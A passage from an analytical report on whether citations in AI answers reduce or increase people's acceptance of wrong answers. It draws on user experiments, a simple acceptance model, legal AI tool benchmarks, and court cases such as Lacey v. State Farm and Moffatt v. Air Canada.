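Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so the acceptance gap was negative. The researchers' choice of questions caused this. They wrote 32 questions based on facts from two National Geographic Kids books, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half got right. On questions like these, the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible than the right one.

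Many participants would therefore have chosen the wrong answer on their own. Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them Theta's, so their figures include both people who already held the wrong belief and people Theta misled.

Theta was also wrong half the time, much more often than most assistants. People ended up with the correct answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 44.5% of the time with neither sources nor an explanation, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

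The best design depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates as before, they would have been correct 69.2% of the time with sources alone, 72.1% with an explanation alone and 74.2% with both. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with sources alone, but they also rejected more right answers than they did with an explanation. Kim and colleagues make the same point. Acceptance rates would probably change, though, if people used an AI that was usually right.

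### People who opened a source

People opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had them. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. In a preliminary study, 16 people who knew a researcher was watching thought aloud while they used ChatGPT, and they checked sources 63.8% of the time.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% for people shown no sources. Opening a source seems to have helped, but Kim and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to open one. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes against 1.08) and may have been more careful in general. They were also correct more often when Theta was right (81.7% against 74.8%).

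Of the people who opened a source, 63% still accepted the wrong answer. They may not have found the relevant sentence, or they may have opened one of the three pages that didn't mention the fact. In the preliminary study, people checked sources 30 times and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer four of those times.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, offers a different explanation for the benefit of sources. People opened them only 22% to 28% of the time, depending on the condition, and the paper suggests that the credibility of the linked sites may have mattered more than what the pages contained. This could explain why people accepted more right answers. But a credible name should make a wrong answer more convincing too, so credibility can't easily explain why they accepted fewer wrong ones.

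### A model of the two effects

A citation can make an answer look credible to people who don't open it, but people who do open it may discover a mistake. Whether citations increase or reduce over-reliance depends on which effect is larger. A simple model can show when each effect is larger. The model doesn't come from any of these studies, and its acceptance rates are invented.

Let *a*₀ be the chance that someone accepts a wrong answer without citations, and *a*₁ the chance that they accept it with citations they haven't checked. Let *c* be the chance that they check the citations (in the earlier calculation, *c* was the effort of checking). As before, *d* is the chance that a check exposes the error.

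A share 1 − *c* of people don't check, and they accept the answer at the rate *a*₁. A share *c*(1 − *d*) check and find nothing wrong, and they accept it at the same rate. The remaining share, *cd*, find the error and reject the answer. Total acceptance with citations is therefore

*a*₁(1 − *c*) + *a*₁*c*(1 − *d*) = *a*₁(1 − *cd*)

Citations reduce over-reliance only if this is less than *a*₀, which means that

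*cd* > 1 − *a*₀/*a*₁

Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers that have no citations and 75% of wrong answers whose citations they don't check. The threshold is then 1 − 0.60/0.75, or 0.20. In the table, the 10% chance of checking is close to how often people in Ding and colleagues' experiment hovered over a citation, and 26% is how often people opened Theta's sources.

| Chance of checking (*c*) | Chance that a check exposes the error (*d*) | *cd* | Wrong answers accepted | Compared with 60% without citations |
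|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 67.5% | More errors accepted |
| 26% | 100% | 0.26 | 55.5% | Fewer errors accepted |
| 26% | 50% | 0.13 | 65.3% | More errors accepted |
| Any | 0% | 0 | 75.0% | More errors accepted |

At the lower rate of checking, citations increase over-reliance even if every check exposes the error. At the higher rate, they reduce over-reliance if every check exposes the error but increase it if only half do.

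In the last row, the parental-leave case, *d* is close to zero, so getting more staff to open the link would hardly reduce the number who accept the wrong figure. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the wrong answers came with pages that mostly had the right facts.

### Where the model is too simple

Under the model's assumptions, people who are suspicious of an answer are no more likely to check it than anyone else. Some people do check for reasons other than suspicion. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one respondent reported checking the links when using the information "for a consequential task". But another checked out of suspicion, looking things up or asking someone "if something seems off".

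This matters because a suspicious person might have rejected the answer anyway. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer with citations, and 75 of them would accept it if nobody checked. If 26 of the 100 check, and every check exposes the error, the result depends on who those 26 are:

- If they are a random selection, 55.5 people on average accept the answer.
- If they include all 25 who would have rejected it anyway, 74 people accept it.
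- If all 26 would otherwise have accepted it, only 49 people accept it.

The second case is probably closer to the truth than the third. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with little trust in chatbots were the most likely to open other pages. If so, the model overestimates how much checking helps.

Citations can also lower the average acceptance of wrong answers while making most people more likely to accept them. Suppose 26% of a company's staff check every citation, the rest check none, and every check exposes the error. If citations raise acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 75% among the 74% who never check, acceptance across the company still falls from 60% to 55.5%.

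A second assumption is that everyone who finds the error rejects the answer. Some people may instead decide that the AI is right or that the page is out of date. If *r* is the chance that someone who finds the error rejects the answer, the condition becomes *cdr* > 1 − *a*₀/*a*₁. In the second row of the table, citations would stop helping if *r* fell below 77%.

The model's last assumption is that people who check and find nothing wrong are as likely to accept the answer as before. But an employee who opens the handbook and reads "12 weeks" will probably become more certain. Suppose people whose check seems to confirm an error accept it 95% of the time. If 26% of people check and *d* is zero, total acceptance is 0.74 × 0.75 + 0.26 × 0.95, or about 80%, and over-reliance increases as more people check.

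Researchers seldom measure these steps separately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. By its classification, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined whether people verified answers and only two examined whether people were skeptical of them. The review also distinguishes trying to verify an answer from succeeding, which is the difference between *c* and *d*.

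### The model with measured figures

Kim and colleagues' results don't fit the invented numbers well. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, people accepted 80.5% of wrong answers without sources, 75.8% of those with sources they didn't open, and 63.0% of those with a source they opened. So *a*₁ was lower than *a*₀, contrary to the model's assumption that unchecked citations would raise acceptance.

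If people who opened sources were otherwise like those who didn't, *d* was 1 − 0.630/0.758, or about 0.17. People opened a source for 25% of the wrong answers that came with sources, so *cd* was only about 0.04. Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 7.9 points. Only 3.2 of those points came from people opening sources, and the other 4.7 came from people accepting fewer wrong answers even when they didn't open the sources.

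Those 4.7 points could be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 10 points. People inclined to believe Theta may also have opened more sources, which would make those who left them closed a more doubtful group from the start. Or some of the web addresses may have revealed the answer, because people saw each address in full and an address often contains words from the page's title. Kim and colleagues' data can't separate these explanations.

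No experiment appears to have shown directly that unopened citations make people accept more wrong answers. The idea comes from studies of trust, which found small effects. Assuming a normal distribution, if acceptance rose by as many standard deviations as trust did in Li and Aral's experiment (0.07) or Ding and colleagues' (0.17), it would go from 60% to about 63% or 66%, respectively.

The threshold for *cd* would then be about 0.04 or 0.10 instead of 0.20. A 26% chance of checking would pass either threshold even if only half of the checks exposed the error. The 0.04 estimated from Kim and colleagues' data would be close to the lower threshold and well below the higher one. The case against citations is therefore weaker if they have only a small effect on trust, but checking a citation still won't expose a mistake that the cited page also contains.

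Some evidence suggests that people find an answer more convincing when it comes with supporting material they can't easily follow. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), 90 people rated the accuracy of ten correct statements about the visitors to an online shop, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was 0.93 when a statement appeared alone and 2.44 when it appeared with the computer code behind it.

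Of the 30 people who saw the code, 17 were beginners or had no programming experience. All 30 together didn't report understanding the system's steps significantly better than people who saw no code. But they also saw the program's output, which they could have compared with the statements. All ten statements were true, so the higher ratings brought people closer to the truth, though the same reaction to a false statement would be over-reliance.

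### Wrong advice without citations

People can accept a lot of wrong advice even when it comes without citations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

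The researchers asked about details that are rarely described online, and the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. The results show how people react when AI is wrong. They don't show how often it is wrong in ordinary use, because more capable models often answered most of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with a different group, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, and people with access to it did so 9.2% of the time. Only one experiment measured confidence. When no money was at stake, people without AI reported an average confidence of 29.6 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for people with it.

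The AI group gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers that people would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Valerio Capraro told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether". The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The last experiment most resembled a search engine that puts an AI summary above its results, because the advice appeared automatically. Some people could also earn 10 cents for each correct answer and lose 10 cents for each wrong one. The shares of wrong answers in this table come from subtracting the other two figures from 100%.

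| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI advice shown, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI advice shown, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

Money made people with AI advice more careful, but they still gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people without the advice. The sums were tiny, and an employee planning months of leave has much more to lose. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked for the answer elsewhere, so the results don't show whether money led to more checking or just to more disagreement with the AI.

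The experiments didn't compare advice with and without citations, and IBM Think notes that they provide no evidence on whether source links would reduce misplaced confidence. But they suggest that *a*₀ can be very high when people know little about a subject. If people already accept 90% of wrong answers, citations can raise acceptance by at most ten points, and the threshold for *cd* can't be higher than 0.10. They could lower acceptance by more than that, provided that the source can expose the error.

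Kim and colleagues' experiment was also limited because people had to choose one of two answers. In ordinary life, someone who finds that a source doesn't support an answer can remain undecided, as the employee could by phoning the personnel office. The experiment couldn't test whether citations make people more willing to remain undecided.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this by showing people right and wrong answers with good and bad citations, and recording which answers they accept. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this that was large enough to be useful.

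The closest study is *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park with six participants. Participants were given quiz questions and ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer cited a page that either supported it or was unrelated, and participants had to press a button to see the source. Some answers also began with "I'm not sure".

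After viewing the source, participants adopted 57.8% of the answers with matching citations and 16.1% of those with unrelated ones. The difference was much smaller across all answers, including those whose sources participants never viewed. When answers did not include the words "I'm not sure", participants adopted 63.3% of those with matching citations and 60.0% of those with unrelated ones.

Sohn and colleagues didn't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers, so their study can't show whether bad citations increased over-reliance. Their figures also imply that when participants didn't view the source, they adopted about 99% of the answers with unrelated citations and only 62% of those with matching ones. This is hard to explain, because people who hadn't viewed the source should have had little way to tell the two apart. With six participants, the difference might be a fluke,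 or the published figures might contain a mistake.

Larger studies have tested parts of this question. Warren and colleagues varied whether a chatbot's answer was correct and whether it showed sources, but they measured trust and perceived accuracy, not whether people adopted the answer. Irons and colleagues planted errors in the output that people checked, but the source documents were genuine, so they didn't test citations to irrelevant pages.

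In Law and colleagues' second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. One was that an online shop had "over 2,000 times" as many sessions from the United States as from Colombia, when the true figure was 1,844 times. People rated wrong statements as less accurate when they came with citations than when they appeared alone. But the software had marked both the wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, which an assistant can't do for an error it hasn't detected. People also saw the evidence without clicking. In the model's terms, *c* and *d* were both close to 1.

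*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tests language models on true and false claims paired with real or fabricated citations, using about 55,000 prompts for each of the four combinations. It also presents every claim without a citation. The results can't show how people would behave, but a similar design would work with people.

A complete version would include eight combinations:

| Citation | With a wrong answer | With a right answer |
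|---|---|---|
| None | Measures over-reliance without citations | Measures acceptance without citations |
| The page supports the answer | Opening it confirms the error, as with the old handbook | Opening it confirms the right answer |
| The page doesn't mention the claim | Opening it shows that the support is missing | Opening it may lead people to reject a right answer |
| The page contradicts the answer | Opening it exposes the error | Opening it may lead people to accept the page's mistake |

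Kim and colleagues' experiment roughly covers four of these conditions: the two without citations, right answers with supporting pages, and wrong answers with contradicting pages. It leaves out wrong answers with supporting or irrelevant sources. It also leaves out right answers with bad citations, which would show how often a bad citation makes people reject a right answer.

For at least some participants, the researchers would also need to decide at random who opens the source. This would give a fair estimate of *d*, which Kim and colleagues' click data can't provide. An "I don't know" option would show whether people who find a bad citation reject the answer or only suspend judgment.

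A study needs about 1,250 decisions for each combination to have the customary 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 70% to 75%, and Sohn and colleagues had 60. If each person made eight decisions, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the full test would need roughly 1,250 people, about a quarter as many as Li and Aral recruited.

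## Reliance on cited answers at work

No published study appears to have measured how often employees accept wrong answers from an assistant that cites their employer's own documents. Nearly all the acceptance and checking rates given so far come from paid volunteers or members of the public who answered quiz questions, searched the web or voted on answers. Those rates may not hold in a workplace, where working conditions could change every term in the acceptance model.

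In that model, citations do the most harm when people readily accept wrong answers whose citations they haven't checked (a high *a*₁) and either rarely check (a low *c*) or rarely find the error when they do (a low *d*).

### How working conditions could change the model

The doubters in Yazan and colleagues' experiment searched the web, but a web search won't find a company's internal leave policy. An employee who doubts the assistant has to open the citation, search the company's files or phone the personnel office. These probably take longer than a Google search, which should lower *c*. The employer's official authority over leave should also raise *a*₁.

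Internal documents also differ in authority. A signed contract may override a general policy, and a policy should count for more than a support ticket, which records one request for help and the reply. If a personnel officer mistakenly told someone "12 weeks" in a ticket last year, the assistant can cite that ticket with the same small number it would use for the policy, and an employee who opens it will find a personnel officer confirming the figure. Old versions of a policy cause the same problem, and both kinds of document lower *d*.

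Sometimes the reader can't open the source. Microsoft's Copilot searches only files that the user has permission to open, so the person who asks should be able to check. But a manager may forward the answer to a new employee who doesn't have access to the cited file, and for that employee *c* is zero. The same is true if a company lets its assistant search files that staff can't open.

When an employer buys a tool and trains people to use it, staff may assume that someone has tested it. The employer's approval also gives them an excuse if the answer is wrong, so they personally lose less by not checking. Both should raise *a*₁ and lower *c*. Time pressure should lower *c* too, because six minutes to look something up in a handbook are harder to spare on a busy day.

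Finally, someone who retypes an AI answer such as "12 weeks" into an email to a colleague usually leaves out the link. The recipient then has no source to check and relies on the sender's reputation instead.

The best evidence for the last three conditions is a single case, *Lacey v. State Farm* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), in which two law firms filed a brief with false citations.

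| Condition | Expected effect | Evidence from workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are internal documents | Raises *a*₁, lowers *c* | None found |
| Several versions coexist | Lowers *d* | Tests show that legal research tools rely on superseded law, but not whether lawyers notice |
| The reader can't open the file | Reduces *c* to zero | None found |
| The employer endorses the tool | Raises *a*₁, lowers *c* | One court case, which doesn't establish a cause |
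| Time is short | Lowers *c* | The same case |
| Someone passes the answer on without its source | Lowers *c* | The same case |

Passing an answer along could make it safer because more people have a chance to check it, but the benefit shrinks if they rely on one another to do so. Suppose three people handle an answer before anyone acts on it. If each independently checks 26% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. If each checks only 10% of the time, assuming that the others have checked, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is barely higher than the 26% chance that one person would check knowing that nobody else will.

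### What workers report

Surveys give a broader picture of how people check AI answers at work, but they have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI for work. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

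This fits the idea that endorsement lowers *c*, if endorsement makes staff more confident in a tool. But the survey can't show whether the confidence or the reduced checking came first. Someone who rarely checks the AI's output finds few mistakes in it, and may become more confident for that reason.

A survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The second figure may be too low, because people who don't check are less likely to discover their mistakes.

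Both surveys asked about AI in general and didn't separate answers with citations from answers without them. Relying on unchecked output is also often reasonable for a low-stakes task, such as rewording an email. The surveys support the view that unchecked use is common at work, but they can't provide a value for *c* or show how citations affect it.

### Legal research tools and their vendors' claims

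Lawyers' use of cited AI answers has received much closer scrutiny than that of most office workers. Their research tools search large databases of statutes and court decisions, including decisions that later courts have overruled. These databases are therefore like a company drive with several versions of the same policy, except that they mark many of the outdated documents.

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant Lexis+ AI. Casetext claimed that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which bought Casetext and owns the legal database Westlaw, claimed that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

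Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims by putting 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last two are Thomson Reuters products, and Ask Practical Law AI draws on articles by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 without giving it any documents. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A separate grader, who hadn't seen the first grades, reached the same overall verdict on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

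The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. By this standard, the answer "12 weeks" with a working link to the 2023 handbook would be a hallucination, although it would be grounded under Google Cloud's definition. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, didn't address the question or gave no citation for its main claims.

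| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

The three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval helped. But when incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with about 44% of Westlaw's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's. If a tool often declines to answer, its overall hallucination rate can understate the risk to someone who has received an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, gives the same overall range of 17% to 33%.

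Westlaw's higher error rate comes partly from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong, and the lawyer has to check each of them.

### What a lawyer would find by opening the citation

Some errors would have been obvious to anyone who opened the source. In response to a question about when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, Ask Practical Law AI described the standard as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one had "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

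Lexis+ AI made the same mistake in a trial run before the main test, but its citation was much more misleading. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overturned, and relied on that decision's description of an older case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LexisNexis's own system for tracking whether a case is still valid gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol. A lawyer who opened the link and looked at the symbol would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, she would have had to know about the 2022 ruling or research it separately.

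Other errors take close reading to catch. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in *Second Life*, an online virtual world. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by Linden, the company that ran *Second Life*. Someone skimming the decision would find almost the same words and could easily mistake them for the court's view. In another answer, the tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

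Magesh and colleagues also compared the tools' answers with the documents they had retrieved, and estimated what contributed to each hallucination. A hallucination can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
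| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw's tool mainly misread relevant documents, while Lexis+ AI more often worked from the wrong ones. Combined with the overall error rates, these shares imply that sources that didn't apply contributed to errors in roughly 6 to 8 of every 100 answers from each of the three tools, even though Westlaw's tool made about twice as many errors overall. These errors most resemble the one from the old handbook, and here too, opening the citation may only seem to confirm the error.

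In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, a feature intended to prevent bad citations left the outdated rule in the answer but removed the link that would have shown a lawyer the error.

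### The vendors' replies

LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that it had never promised perfection. It accepted that no generative AI tool is fully accurate, but maintained that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. That claim can be true if it means only that each link leads to a real legal document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, in every answer would pass the same test. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may well take it as a claim about the answers.

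Thomson Reuters had a fair complaint about the first version of the study, which tested only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. In Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, a spokesperson said the company didn't intend this tool for research into statutes and court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) added that the "nearly zero" claim was about Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers hadn't yet tested.

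Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to that tool three times, and granted it after they released their first results. The tool then hallucinated more often than either of the others. The complaint about intended use explains why Ask Practical Law AI left so many questions unanswered, but not why some of its answers contradicted the articles they cited.

The company also disputed the results for Westlaw. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, put the tool's accuracy at about 90% in internal tests based on how customers use it. Magesh and colleagues measured 42%, but they didn't count incomplete answers as accurate. If only hallucinations count as failures, Westlaw's score rises to 67%, still about 23 points below Dahn's figure.

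The choice of questions could account for much of that. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard ones, such as those on which courts disagree, and they don't present their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. A vendor knows what its customers ask, but it also benefits from a high score. Even if 90% of answers were correct, a lawyer who used ten independent answers in a brief would have a 65% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

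Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argued that the debate had neglected how much harm errors cause and how useful a flawed answer can still be. He has a point, and Magesh and colleagues concede that an overruled case can be a helpful place to start research. The harm depends largely on whether the lawyer checks the answer before using it, which neither the company's accuracy figure nor the academic test measured.

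### Newer tests

The most useful later comparison is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. *VLAIR* tested ChatGPT and three specialised legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions. Vals AI collected their answers in July 2025 and asked lawyers from a US firm to answer the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told who had written them.

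Half of the score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the cited sources and 10% for clarity and presentation. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products, but the legal products averaged six points higher on sources. A lawyer who judged accuracy by the citations would therefore have overrated the legal products.

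These scores don't show that error rates have fallen from a third to a fifth since 2024, because Vals AI gave partial credit, used different questions and told the products which body of law to search, such as federal case law. On average, the products scored 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction than on the rest.

The choice of products matters even more. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. In his reply to the earlier study, Dahn had encouraged customers to compare Thomson Reuters' products with others, but the published comparison includes no Thomson Reuters product. Vals AI also discloses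 that at least one participant is its customer.

The lawyers' score shows that rejecting an AI answer is also risky, because the lawyer's own research may be wrong. Vals AI thinks the comparison is somewhat unfair to the lawyers, since their shorter answers sometimes left out points the graders were looking for. The lawyers had fewer zero-scoring answers than the AI products.

A trial with law students comes closer to measuring reliance, because researchers graded the work people produced with the tools. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared work done with Vincent AI (a legal assistant that uses RAG), o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers) and no AI. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a University of Michigan law school magazine, 127 students each completed six tasks, two under each condition, and the researchers randomly assigned the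 tasks to conditions.

Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130% where the gain was statistically significant. Work done with Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than work done without AI.

This is encouraging evidence for retrieval-based tools, and evidence against the assumption that cited answers always make professional work less reliable. But Vincent AI may have made few mistakes on these tasks, or it may have made more and the students may have caught them. In the first case, students who never checked would have done just as well, but they would miss the error on a task where the tool was wrong. The study also differs from professional work in that the students had no client, and no colleague who might already have checked.

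### False citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*

By October 2025, Vals AI had counted more than 370 reported cases worldwide in which a court document prepared with AI contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. This count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents prepared with AI lawyers filed or how many errors went unnoticed. One of these cases produced sworn accounts of who relied on what.

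Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and the two sides disagreed about which documents the company could withhold. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside official who handles part of a case. Lacey's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, filed a ten-page brief with him on 14 April 2025.

Wilner went to Westlaw to read several of the decisions the brief cited. He found that one case, *Booth v. Allstate*, didn't appear to exist, and that a long quotation from a real case, *National Steel Products*, wasn't in the decision. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases didn't exist, and several quotations were invented.

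Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, had prepared an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers used it in the brief. He stated under oath that he had used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, and briefly Google's Gemini. He said he didn't know whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had copied something incorrectly. The case therefore doesn't prove that a commercial legal tool invented the citations.

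The accounts do show how the checking failed. Copeland was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the filing. He had recently learned about CoCounsel at a firm training session, and he already knew that his professional duties included checking AI's sources. He assumed that someone had checked the brief's citations. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, assumed that finalising the brief would include a check. He hadn't doubted the citations in the outline because he had worked with Copeland for years and respected him.

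K&L Gates blocked untrained lawyers from using CoCounsel and similar tools, and neither Keech nor the associate working on the brief had access. But the rule couldn't protect them from AI-generated research in an outline from their colleague Copeland. He hadn't mentioned that he had used AI, and they hadn't asked.

Wilner emailed the lawyers about the two problems he had found, and about two hours later they sent a corrected version that still contained about half a dozen errors. They had kept the sentence about how sceptical California courts are of claims like State Farm's and replaced *Booth* with a decision by the Supreme Court of Arizona, much as an AI system using post-hoc citation writes a claim first and then looks for a source to support it.

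Checking just a few citations would probably have revealed a problem. If nine of the 27 were faulty and a lawyer had read three chosen at random, she would have had about a 72% chance of finding at least one faulty citation. If she had only confirmed that the three cases existed, she would have had about a 21% chance of finding at least one of the two invented cases. But a check that finds some errors can miss others. Wilner's first check found two, and the lawyers treated those as the whole problem.

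Wilner wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the authorities in the brief and had looked them up to learn more, so he was not checking out of suspicion. The citations made the argument more convincing but also led him to discover the invented cases, the same two opposing effects that the acceptance model describes. He was concerned that he had almost included invented cases in his own order, where later readers would have had even more reason to trust them.

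He also observed that the false citations were fairly accurate about the law. Lawyers on the case found other decisions that made some of the same points. Someone who accepted those points would have been right about the law but wrong about which courts had stated it. Wilner rejected this as an excuse because a court needs to know whether a decision exists and what it held.

### Who answers for the error

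Because of a mistake Lacey had no part in, Wilner refused to consider the briefs and denied her the documents she had sought in that dispute. He ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100, including $26,100 for the cost of his own work on the matter, and Lacey owed none of it. He didn't penalise any individual lawyer because he considered their apologies and admissions sincere.

American lawyers can't shift this responsibility to a tool. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Magesh and colleagues write that a lawyer who verifies every statement by hand loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save, while one who doesn't may breach her professional duties.

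Courts have also considered how people respond once someone finds the error. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California discusses several examples. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a judge found no bad faith after a lawyer disclosed that she couldn't verify the citations in a colleague's brief. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), a judge penalised a lawyer who gave a misleading explanation of where false citations had come from. In *Saxena v. Martinez-Hernandez* (2025), a litigant lost the whole lawsuit for refusing to accept responsibility for invented cases.

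A customer has no duty to check a chatbot's answer. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024) is a tribunal's decision on a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after travel.

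Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the refund. The decision doesn't record whether Moffatt opened the link. Moffatt did phone the airline on the day of the chat to ask how large the discount would be, but that didn't check the statement that was wrong. There was no evidence that the person on the phone mentioned the deadline.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline hadn't explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He called the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. He awarded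 Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

A single click would probably have exposed the error, so *d* was close to 1, but the link still didn't protect the airline. The decision doesn't establish how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave no information about it. The conversation was in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have been an older program with prepared replies. The reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, since Rivers held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website.

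Neither ruling deals with an employee who relies on her employer's own assistant. If she plans her leave around an answer based on the old handbook, she is closer to Moffatt, because the company controls both the assistant and the documents and she has no obvious reason to distrust one file more than another. A personnel officer who copies the same answer into a letter to staff is closer to Copeland, because other people rely on her to have checked it. Employment law may treat both employees' situations differently from a consumer claim or a court filing.

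The software's maker was not held responsible in either case. In *Lacey*, there was no basis for blaming it, because Copeland couldn't tell whether he or a tool had made the mistake. An employee who keeps a figure but not the answer it came from would have the same difficulty.

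## Designs that put the evidence beside the claim

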